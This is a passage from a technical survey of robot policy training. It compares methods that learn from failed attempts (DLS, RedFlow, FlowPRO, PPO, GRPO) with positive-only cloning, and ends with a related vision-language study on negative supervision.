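RECAP has to learn where attempts go wrong, while a simulator can check directly whether the robot is holding the mug. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) uses such checks in a method called DLS (Discover, Localize, Shape). DLS first trains a flow-matching policy on 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The policy then practices in 128 parallel copies of a simulated scene that matches the real one.

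For each task, the researchers write rules that divide it into stages and give each stage a share of the credit. In a failed attempt, every completed stage gets a reward $r$ equal to the total credit the robot earned, and the stage where the attempt failed gets zero. The researchers then convert each reward to a signed label using $y = 2r - 1$.

In the pick-and-place task, a robot that drops the object halfway to the coaster scores 0.10 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and half of the 0.20 for carrying, or 0.45 in total.

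| Stage | Share of credit | Label from the final result alone | DLS label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Grasp | 0.25 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Carry | 0.20 | −1 | −1 |
| Place | 0.45 | not reached | not reached |

The good grasp's label is now only slightly negative. Completed stages get a positive label only if the robot earned more than half of the total credit. An attempt that fails halfway through the grasp earns 0.225, so even a perfect reach gets a label of −0.55.

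Under the rules, a stage also counts as complete once the robot has passed it, even if the robot later undoes it. A robot that drops the object is therefore still counted as being in the carrying stage. If it picks the object up again correctly but runs out of time, the second grasp gets a label of −1. This should be uncommon, because completed stages stayed complete in 96.4% of attempts.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues took 192 failed attempts and reset the simulator to various points in each. They ran the policy 16 to 32 times from each point and looked for the moment when its chance of success fell below 50%. The DLS labels marked the correct stage in 78.1% of the attempts. Always naming the most common stage would have been right in 52.1%, and a score based on distance to the goal was right in 46.4%.

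Assigning blame more accurately also improved the policy. It succeeded in 79.4% of simulated attempts with DLS labels, compared with 67.7% when training used only the final result. Both versions learned from failures, so the difference comes from how the labels distributed credit and blame, not from having negative examples. When the researchers reversed the order of the stage weights, success fell to 63.3%, lower than with no stages.

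### How the sign reverses the update

During practice, a program adds random noise to the steps in which the flow-matching policy builds an action, so that the robot tries slightly different motions. Let $d$ be the random deviation at one step, in units of the noise's standard deviation. Let $m$ be how far training has since moved the policy's own prediction along the same axis. For a single number, the DLS loss simplifies to

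$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-2\,y\,d\,m}\big)$$

Suppose the noise moved the gripper to the right, with $d = 1$. One training step of size 1, starting from $m = 0$, changes $m$ by $y \times d$:

| Label of the action | Change in $m$ | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (fast success) | +1 | moves right, toward what the robot did |
| −0.10 (good grasp, later drop) | −0.10 | moves slightly left |
| −1 (stage that failed) | −1 | moves left, away from what the robot did |

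The sign of the label determines whether training pushes the policy toward an action or away from it, and the size of the label determines how strongly. Unlike RECAP, DLS pushes the policy away from bad actions.

This push weakens as the policy moves in the desired direction. With a label of −1, it has less than 4% of its initial strength when $m = -2$. The full loss also limits the push by including ordinary cloning of the 50 real demonstrations. Without the cloning term, success under unfamiliar conditions dropped by 10 to 13 points.

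A move to the left may still be wrong, because the random deviation may not have caused the drop and nobody has shown that the opposite motion works. DLS can correct such errors because it discards the old attempts and collects new ones after each round. On a real robot, policies trained with DLS scored higher on average than those trained with supervised fine-tuning and two standard reinforcement learning methods.

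The method requires a simulation of every task. Adding a task takes about two hours of work and 35 lines of rules, provided that digital models of the objects already exist. The practice stage takes 24 hours on four Nvidia H200 processors.

### RedFlow: finding a better action in other attempts

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *RedFlow* that a score identifies actions to avoid but not what the policy should do instead. The penalties in the SAFI tests had the same weakness. RedFlow looks for alternatives in the robot's other attempts, without human corrections or new practice.

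A pretrained model first estimates from video how far the task has progressed, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Each action chunk then gets a score:

$$\hat A = \text{change in progress around the chunk} \pm b$$

The program adds $b$ if the whole attempt succeeded and subtracts it if the attempt failed. In most of the simulated tests, $b$ was 0.15. If progress rises by 0.25 around the good grasp of the mug, the score is 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10, so the grasp counts as good despite the failure. If progress falls by 0.20 around the drop, the score is −0.35. A slow but necessary motion that raises progress by only 0.05 scores −0.10 and counts as bad.

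These scores are also imprecise about timing, because they compare progress ten chunks before an action with progress ten chunks after it. That span is about 100 commands, in attempts of at most 240, so dropping the object soon after a good grasp can lower the grasp's score.

Next, the program groups chunks with similar progress and similar arm positions. If a bad chunk shares a group with good ones, the weighted average of the good chunks becomes the correction for the bad one. For the dropped mug, this could be the average of several successful carrying motions that began with the arm in a similar position. The grouping doesn't use the camera images, so the mug or the coaster may have been somewhere else in those attempts.

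The loss has three parts. The first trains the policy to imitate every chunk, with more weight on chunks that have higher scores. The second pushes the policy's prediction away from bad chunks when it is close to them, and the third pulls it toward the corrections.

With the published settings, however, the imitation weights are nearly equal, at 0.51 for the good grasp and 0.47 for the drop. The push away from the drop has a weight of at most 0.16, so the loss still pulls the policy toward the drop overall, but less strongly. The correction then shifts the target toward the better motion. RedFlow's negative signal is therefore much milder than DLS's, which suits a method that can't collect new attempts to check its estimates.

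### How much the corrections help

Yan and colleagues started from a deliberately weak π0 policy, trained on as few as 58 demonstrations, and collected 1,536 attempts for each LIBERO suite. Training on these attempts with RedFlow raised average success over the four suites from 56.2% to 68.2%. AWR reached 62.3% with the same attempts and scores.

On a real two-armed robot, with 100 attempts per task, success rose from 36% to 67% at folding clothes, from 71% to 84% at clearing a table, and from 63% to 73% at sweeping blocks into a dustpan, though the last gain could be chance.

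The next table shows what each part contributed, as average success over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.9% |
| Weighted imitation only | 65.7% |
| Imitation and push away from bad chunks | 63.5% |
| Imitation and corrections | 68.8% |
| All three parts | 72.5% |
| All three parts, without the low-quality attempts | 68.0% |

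More than half of the gain comes from imitating the robot's own attempts. Adding only the push away from bad chunks raised success on LIBERO-Spatial from 63.8% to 70.4% but lowered it on LIBERO-Goal from 70.4% to 55.6%. With corrections as well, success on Goal was 71.2%, which supports the objection that a policy also needs training on what to do instead.

Including low-quality attempts improved the full method by 4.5 points. This gain doesn't isolate the effect of failure labels, because even good attempts contain some chunks with negative scores, and removing the low-quality attempts also leaves less data.

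The method of assigning blame mattered more than any single part of the loss. Across all four suites, scores based only on the final result gave a 54.1% success rate, slightly below the starting policy. Scores based only on progress gave 62.2%, and combining the two gave 68.2%. When the researchers shuffled the success and failure labels among attempts, the success rate was 38.2%, so assigning blame wrongly can be worse than not training further.

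Corrections were available for only 11.6% of the bad chunks in the three suites. The others had no good chunk in their group, often because none of the robot's attempts from that situation made clear progress. When the program assigned corrections to these chunks anyway, success fell from 72.5% to 61.0%. In such situations, the robot would need more practice or a person to demonstrate the right action.

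## Direct comparisons of positive-only and negative-signal training

Like RedFlow, many methods with a negative signal also add data. Experiments that train several methods side by side can show how much the negative signal contributes only if the methods are otherwise similar.

### Corrections with and without the mistakes

Wu and colleagues compared FlowPRO with four other methods on four two-handed tasks: packing cosmetics, capping a pen, plugging in a USB lamp and packing a pencil case. Every method started from the same cloned policy and went through three rounds of human corrections. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested it 100 times per task for each seed. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

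| Method | Negative signal | Success (π0) | Time (π0) | Success (π0.5) | Time (π0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | none | 83.5% | 39.0 s | 84.8% | 36.5 s |
| DAgger with better mixing | none | 88.3% | 36.5 s | 90.3% | 34.0 s |
| Advantage conditioning | good/bad label in the input | 91.3% | 31.5 s | 91.8% | 29.8 s |
| TPO | ranked trajectories | 90.3% | 34.8 s | 92.3% | 30.5 s |
| FlowPRO | ranked actions | 95.5% | 28.0 s | 96.5% | 25.5 s |

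Plain DAgger mixes the corrections evenly into the demonstrations, so in the cosmetics task the first 40 corrections made up only about 5% of the recordings. The second version of DAgger keeps them separate and draws 80% of each training batch from them in the first round, as FlowPRO does. With π0.5, this change raised success by 5.5 points, nearly half of FlowPRO's 11.8-point lead over plain DAgger. With π0, it raised success by 4.8 points, compared with FlowPRO's lead of 12.0 points.

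The remaining six or seven points are a better estimate of what FlowPRO's loss adds, and they are probably not due to chance. When Wu and colleagues pooled all tasks and both base models, FlowPRO's odds of success were 2.9 times those of the better-mixed DAgger, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 4.5. But some of this lead may come from FlowPRO's regularizer, which DAgger lacks. The corrections may also have differed, if people in later rounds were correcting the mistakes of each method's own policy.

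Advantage conditioning and TPO also learned from the mistakes, but they beat the better-mixed DAgger by only 1.5 to 3 points. Both differed from their original versions. Advantage conditioning took its labels directly from the human corrections, without RECAP's value function, so it treated every action on a failed path as bad. TPO used FlowPRO's loss, summed over whole trajectories, so FlowPRO's lead of four to five points over TPO comes mainly from comparing individual actions.

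FlowPRO was also the fastest, though the times are averages over all attempts and may partly reflect its lower failure rate. The experiment measured how well the robot performed a known task, not whether it could choose the right task from an instruction.

### Practice in simulation

Chen and colleagues compared DLS with cloning and with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. All three reinforcement learning methods use failures as a negative signal. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the other attempts in its group:

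$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Subtracting the average reward makes the advantage of failed attempts negative, so training makes their actions less likely. Instead of this average, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) uses a learned critic's prediction of the expected reward, and it limits how far each update can change the policy.

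The table shows results for π0.5 on a real robot arm. For each task, the first number is successes in 30 attempts under familiar conditions, and the second is for changed lighting, backgrounds and object positions. The averages are percentages with 95% intervals.

| Training | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert plug | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 50 real demonstrations | 22, 18 | 17, 14 | 22, 15 | 67.8 (57.6–76.5) | 52.2 (42.0–62.2) |
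| Cloning, 100 real demonstrations | 25, 19 | 22, 14 | 24, 16 | 78.9 (69.4–86.0) | 54.4 (44.2–64.3) |
| Cloning, 50 real and 1,000 simulated | 19, 15 | 15, 12 | 17, 10 | 56.7 (46.4–66.4) | 41.1 (31.5–51.4) |
| The same data, then GRPO | 23, 21 | 19, 17 | 25, 20 | 74.4 (64.6–82.3) | 64.4 (54.1–73.6) |
| The same data, then PPO | 26, 22 | 21, 18 | 26, 21 | 81.1 (71.8–87.9) | 67.8 (57.6–76.5) |
| The same data, then DLS | 27, 24 | 22, 20 | 27, 21 | 84.4 (75.6–90.5) | 72.2 (62.2–80.4) |

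DLS beat PPO by three successes out of 90 under familiar conditions and by four under changed ones. With π0, the margins were one and five. Over all 360 attempts per method, DLS led by 3.6 percentage points, close to the difference of about 3.2 points that chance alone typically produces.

Chen and colleagues also trained PPO with the stage-based labels from DLS. PPO's average success rates rose to 83.3% and 70.0%, a gain of two successes in each condition. DLS still had one more success than PPO in the first condition and two more in the second. These differences are too small to show whether the labels or the update rule matters more.

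The gain over cloning is clearer. Under changed conditions, DLS's success rate was 17.8 percentage points higher than that of policies cloned from twice as many real demonstrations. However, the cloned policies didn't train on attempts of their own, while DLS, with the published settings, makes 1,024 simulated attempts per round, or about 61,000 over 60 rounds. The comparison doesn't include a policy cloned from only the successful attempts, so it doesn't show how much the failures added. Simulated data don't automatically help, since adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations made the cloned policy worse.

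### Changes in appearance, wording and motion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025) examined which kinds of change reinforcement learning helps with. They trained OpenVLA in simulation to pick up an object and put it on a plate. The cloned policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates paths for the arm. Increasing the number of demonstrations to as many as 64,000 did not improve it further. The reinforcement learning policy, trained with PPO, started from a model first trained on 140 demonstrations. It then practiced the task, with a small reward for grasping the correct object and a larger one for placing it.

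The table averages their success rates over the tests in each category.

| Condition | Cloning | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 78.1% | 93.8% | 15.7 |
| Vision: new tables, textures and image noise | 64.2% | 76.6% | 12.4 |
| Semantics: new objects, receptacles and wording | 54.0% | 72.8% | 18.7 |
| Execution: new positions and poses, objects that move | 39.8% | 78.3% | 38.5 |

PPO helped most when the robot had to move differently. In one test, the object jumped to a new place partway through the attempt, and PPO raised the success rate from 28.6% to 74.5%. The cloned policy often carried on despite its position errors, which the demonstrations never showed. PPO also scored higher in tests with visual changes, but it was no more robust to them, since both policies kept about 82% of their success rate under familiar conditions.

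The semantic tests are less informative about instruction following than they appear. PPO raised success with reworded instructions from 67.2% with cloning to 89.1%, but those scenes held only one object and one plate, so the robot could infer the task from the image. In scenes with two familiar objects, where the robot had to choose, success rose from 61.5% to 75.0%. Correct grasps rose only from 79.7% to 82.3%, so most of the improvement came after the choice of object. With two unfamiliar objects, correct grasps rose more, from 65.6% to 75.0%.

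This is because each practice scene had only one object, so the policy never lost a reward by picking up the wrong one. Its failures gave it feedback on grasping and placing, but not on choosing the right object.

PPO also visited a wider range of positions and arm angles than the planner's demonstrations covered. The planner could have supplied correct actions for those situations, as an expert does in DAgger, but the experiment didn't test this. It therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the new situations.

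Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO and DPO, with two random seeds each, and PPO did better than both. For DPO, they used GRAPE's trajectory-wise version but ranked attempts only by the sparse task reward, omitting GRAPE's more detailed scores. They suspect that this reward distinguished poorly between attempts and that the fixed dataset differed too much from what the policy later encountered. PPO kept collecting new attempts, so its comparison with DPO varied the data source as well as the loss. The result is therefore weak evidence against preference pairs in general, especially pairs of individual actions.

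### Demonstrations as an anchor during practice

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) later used the same benchmark in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* to test whether demonstrations still help once reinforcement learning begins. They first trained a stronger cloned policy, using 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and stopping training early. It averaged 62% success under changed conditions, compared with about 55% for the earlier cloned policy. PPO's advantage over cloning shrank from about 20 points to 15, so part of the original gap came from a weak baseline.

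They then added demonstrations to PPO in two ways. DataBC adds the ordinary cloning loss on recorded demonstrations. RefKL instead penalizes the policy for moving away from the cloned one:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the PPO loss and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen cloned policy. The weight $\beta$ stays at 0.6 for the first 100,000 practice steps, then falls to zero by step 300,000. The table shows success rates in percent.

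| Training | Practice steps | Familiar | Execution | Language | Vision | Average when changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0 | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 67 | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| PPO, starting from the cloned policy | 1 million | 87 | 51 | 69 | 78 | 69 |
| PPO with DataBC | 1 million | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| PPO with RefKL | 1 million | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 77 |
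| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 82 | 75 | 76 | 77 |

With RefKL, PPO reached the same average with half as much practice. Starting from the cloned policy helped less, particularly on execution, where success was only five points higher than with cloning. The demonstrations were most useful as a continuing part of the loss, at least early in practice. When the researchers kept $\beta$ constant instead of reducing it, success on familiar tasks fell from 93% to 86%.

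These results come from one or two training runs per method and may vary considerably. With $\beta = 0.1$, RefKL reached 68% under familiar conditions and 52% under changed ones, below PPO with no anchor. There is no obvious reason for a weak anchor to do worse than both a strong one and none, so some of this difference may be chance. The experiment also doesn't test negative signals separately, because every version of PPO uses them.

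### Turning mistakes into correct answers

Vision-language models offer a more direct test of whether training needs negative examples. In *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (CVPR 2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue that DPO's advantage comes from the information in the rejected answers, not from the pairwise loss. If the reference model is left out, the quantity inside the DPO loss is the SFT loss on the rejected answer minus the SFT loss on the chosen answer, whereas ordinary SFT uses only the chosen answer.

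Their method, nSFT, puts the missing information into correct examples:

1. The model answers a question about an image, and this answer becomes the rejected one.
2. A language model such as GPT-4 compares it with a reference answer, using a list of common visual errors.
3. It writes new questions and correct answers about the mistakes. If the model took a travel book for a recipe book, one new question is whether this is a recipe book, with the answer "No".
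4. The model trains on the reference answer and the new examples with the ordinary SFT loss.

(For images of book covers, a program can find the errors without GPT-4.)

The researchers applied nSFT, ordinary SFT and three versions of DPO to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Each training set had 10,000 examples. The table shows the average improvement in points across eight benchmarks, calculated from their published totals.

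| Training | Book covers | Short captions | Longer descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GT-DPO | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| SeVa | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| SIMA | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| nSFT | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

A positive-only loss can match DPO if the correct examples address the model's own mistakes. The new questions also add training text, and GPT-4 adds its own knowledge. But targeting those mistakes seems to matter, because removing the list of errors eliminated most of the gain in a smaller test.

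Zhu and colleagues also found that staying close to the reference model explains part of DPO's advantage over ordinary SFT. Averaged over three benchmarks, SFT scored 62.5, SFT with a penalty for moving away from the reference scored 63.2, and DPO scored 63.7. The penalty closed more than half of the gap without any information about rejected answers. This supports the suspicion that some of the gains of KTO and FlowPRO on robots come from their reference policies.

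DPO still did better on the worst answers. For short captions, the ten least accurate answers averaged 0.7 out of 10 with nSFT, compared with 1.1 and 1.7 for two versions of DPO. A similar difference could matter a lot on a robot, where one bad action can break something.

A second study of vision-language models, *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), compared DPO and GRPO with ordinary SFT, and its results favored training with negative signals. It reports that GRPO led SFT by an average of 3.1 points after 1,500 training steps with otherwise identical settings. This is compatible with the nSFT result, because ordinary SFT had no examples built from the model's mistakes.

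The nSFT method transfers only partly to robots. GPT-4 can correct a false statement about an image in words, but correcting a failed grasp requires a new motion, usually from a person or a planner. The method is better suited to mistakes in following instructions. If a robot picks up the mug when asked for the bowl, a program can relabel the recording "pick up the mug" and use it as a correct example. If earlier demonstrations in that scene showed only the bowl, this would add a second task. Relabeling would not teach a motion the robot has never made, and the robot's most common mistake is to repeat a task it already knows.

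### Costs and gains across methods

The next table compares the main robot methods. Gains are in percentage points over the best positive-only control that used the same new data, or over the best available control if none did. The tests differ too much to rank the methods by the size of their gains.

| Method | Source of negatives | Extra data, human time or compute | What the test measured | Gain | Control with the same data? |
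|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPRO | mistakes that people then corrected | 90–161 corrections per task; four H20 processors | execution | 6–7 | yes |
| KTO with reweighting | last 10 actions before a takeover | 50 supervised attempts per task; reference policy | execution | 8.5 | yes |
| TPO in GRAPE | low-scoring attempts | new robot attempts; reference policy | execution | 19.0 on real robots, 2.7 on LIBERO | no |
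| VISTA | actions from other images | no new robot data; extra training stages | execution | 3.1 | yes |
| CounterAlign | swapped instructions and motions, the policy's own motions | no new robot data; at least five H200 processors instead of one | new positions and new tasks | 15.1 | yes |
| CoVer | motions from other demonstrations | reworded instructions; 40 candidates per decision | unusual commands | 12–13 | yes, but without candidates |
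| RECAP | slow or failed actions | hundreds of attempts; value function | execution and speed | unknown | no |
| DLS | failed stages in simulation | two hours of setup per task; 96 processor-hours | execution | 5.6 familiar, 17.8 changed | no |
| RedFlow | actions with little progress or in failed attempts | 1,536 attempts per suite; progress model | execution | 3.7 | yes |
| PPO | failed attempts in simulation | 2 million practice steps; about 42 hours on one A100 processor | mostly execution | 10 familiar, 15 changed | no |

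More than half of CounterAlign's gain appeared before training included any mismatched instructions, so even a control with the same data doesn't isolate the effect of the negative signal.

### Comparisons that are still missing

No published experiment appears to compare preference training with contrastive training on an instruction-following test. *Learning from Failures* (2026) studies the related question of when contrastive training after the initial stage beats success conditioning. Two robot methods come close to comparing preference and contrastive training directly. *VISTA* builds preference pairs from mismatched examples, but does so to make the policy depend more on the image. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* combines the two kinds of training. Its policy generates several description-motion pairs, a contrastive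 model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The policy then trains with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

LIBERO-CF, from *When Vision Overrides Language*, would be a suitable test. Researchers could start from one cloned policy and give each method the same scenes and number of training steps. One version would train on preference pairs for the new instructions, a second on mismatched instructions, and a third by cloning the correct motions from the preference pairs. The third version should also stay close to the reference policy, so that this constraint alone could not explain a difference in results. Measuring both the grounding rate and success would show whether a method improved the choice of object or only the grasp.
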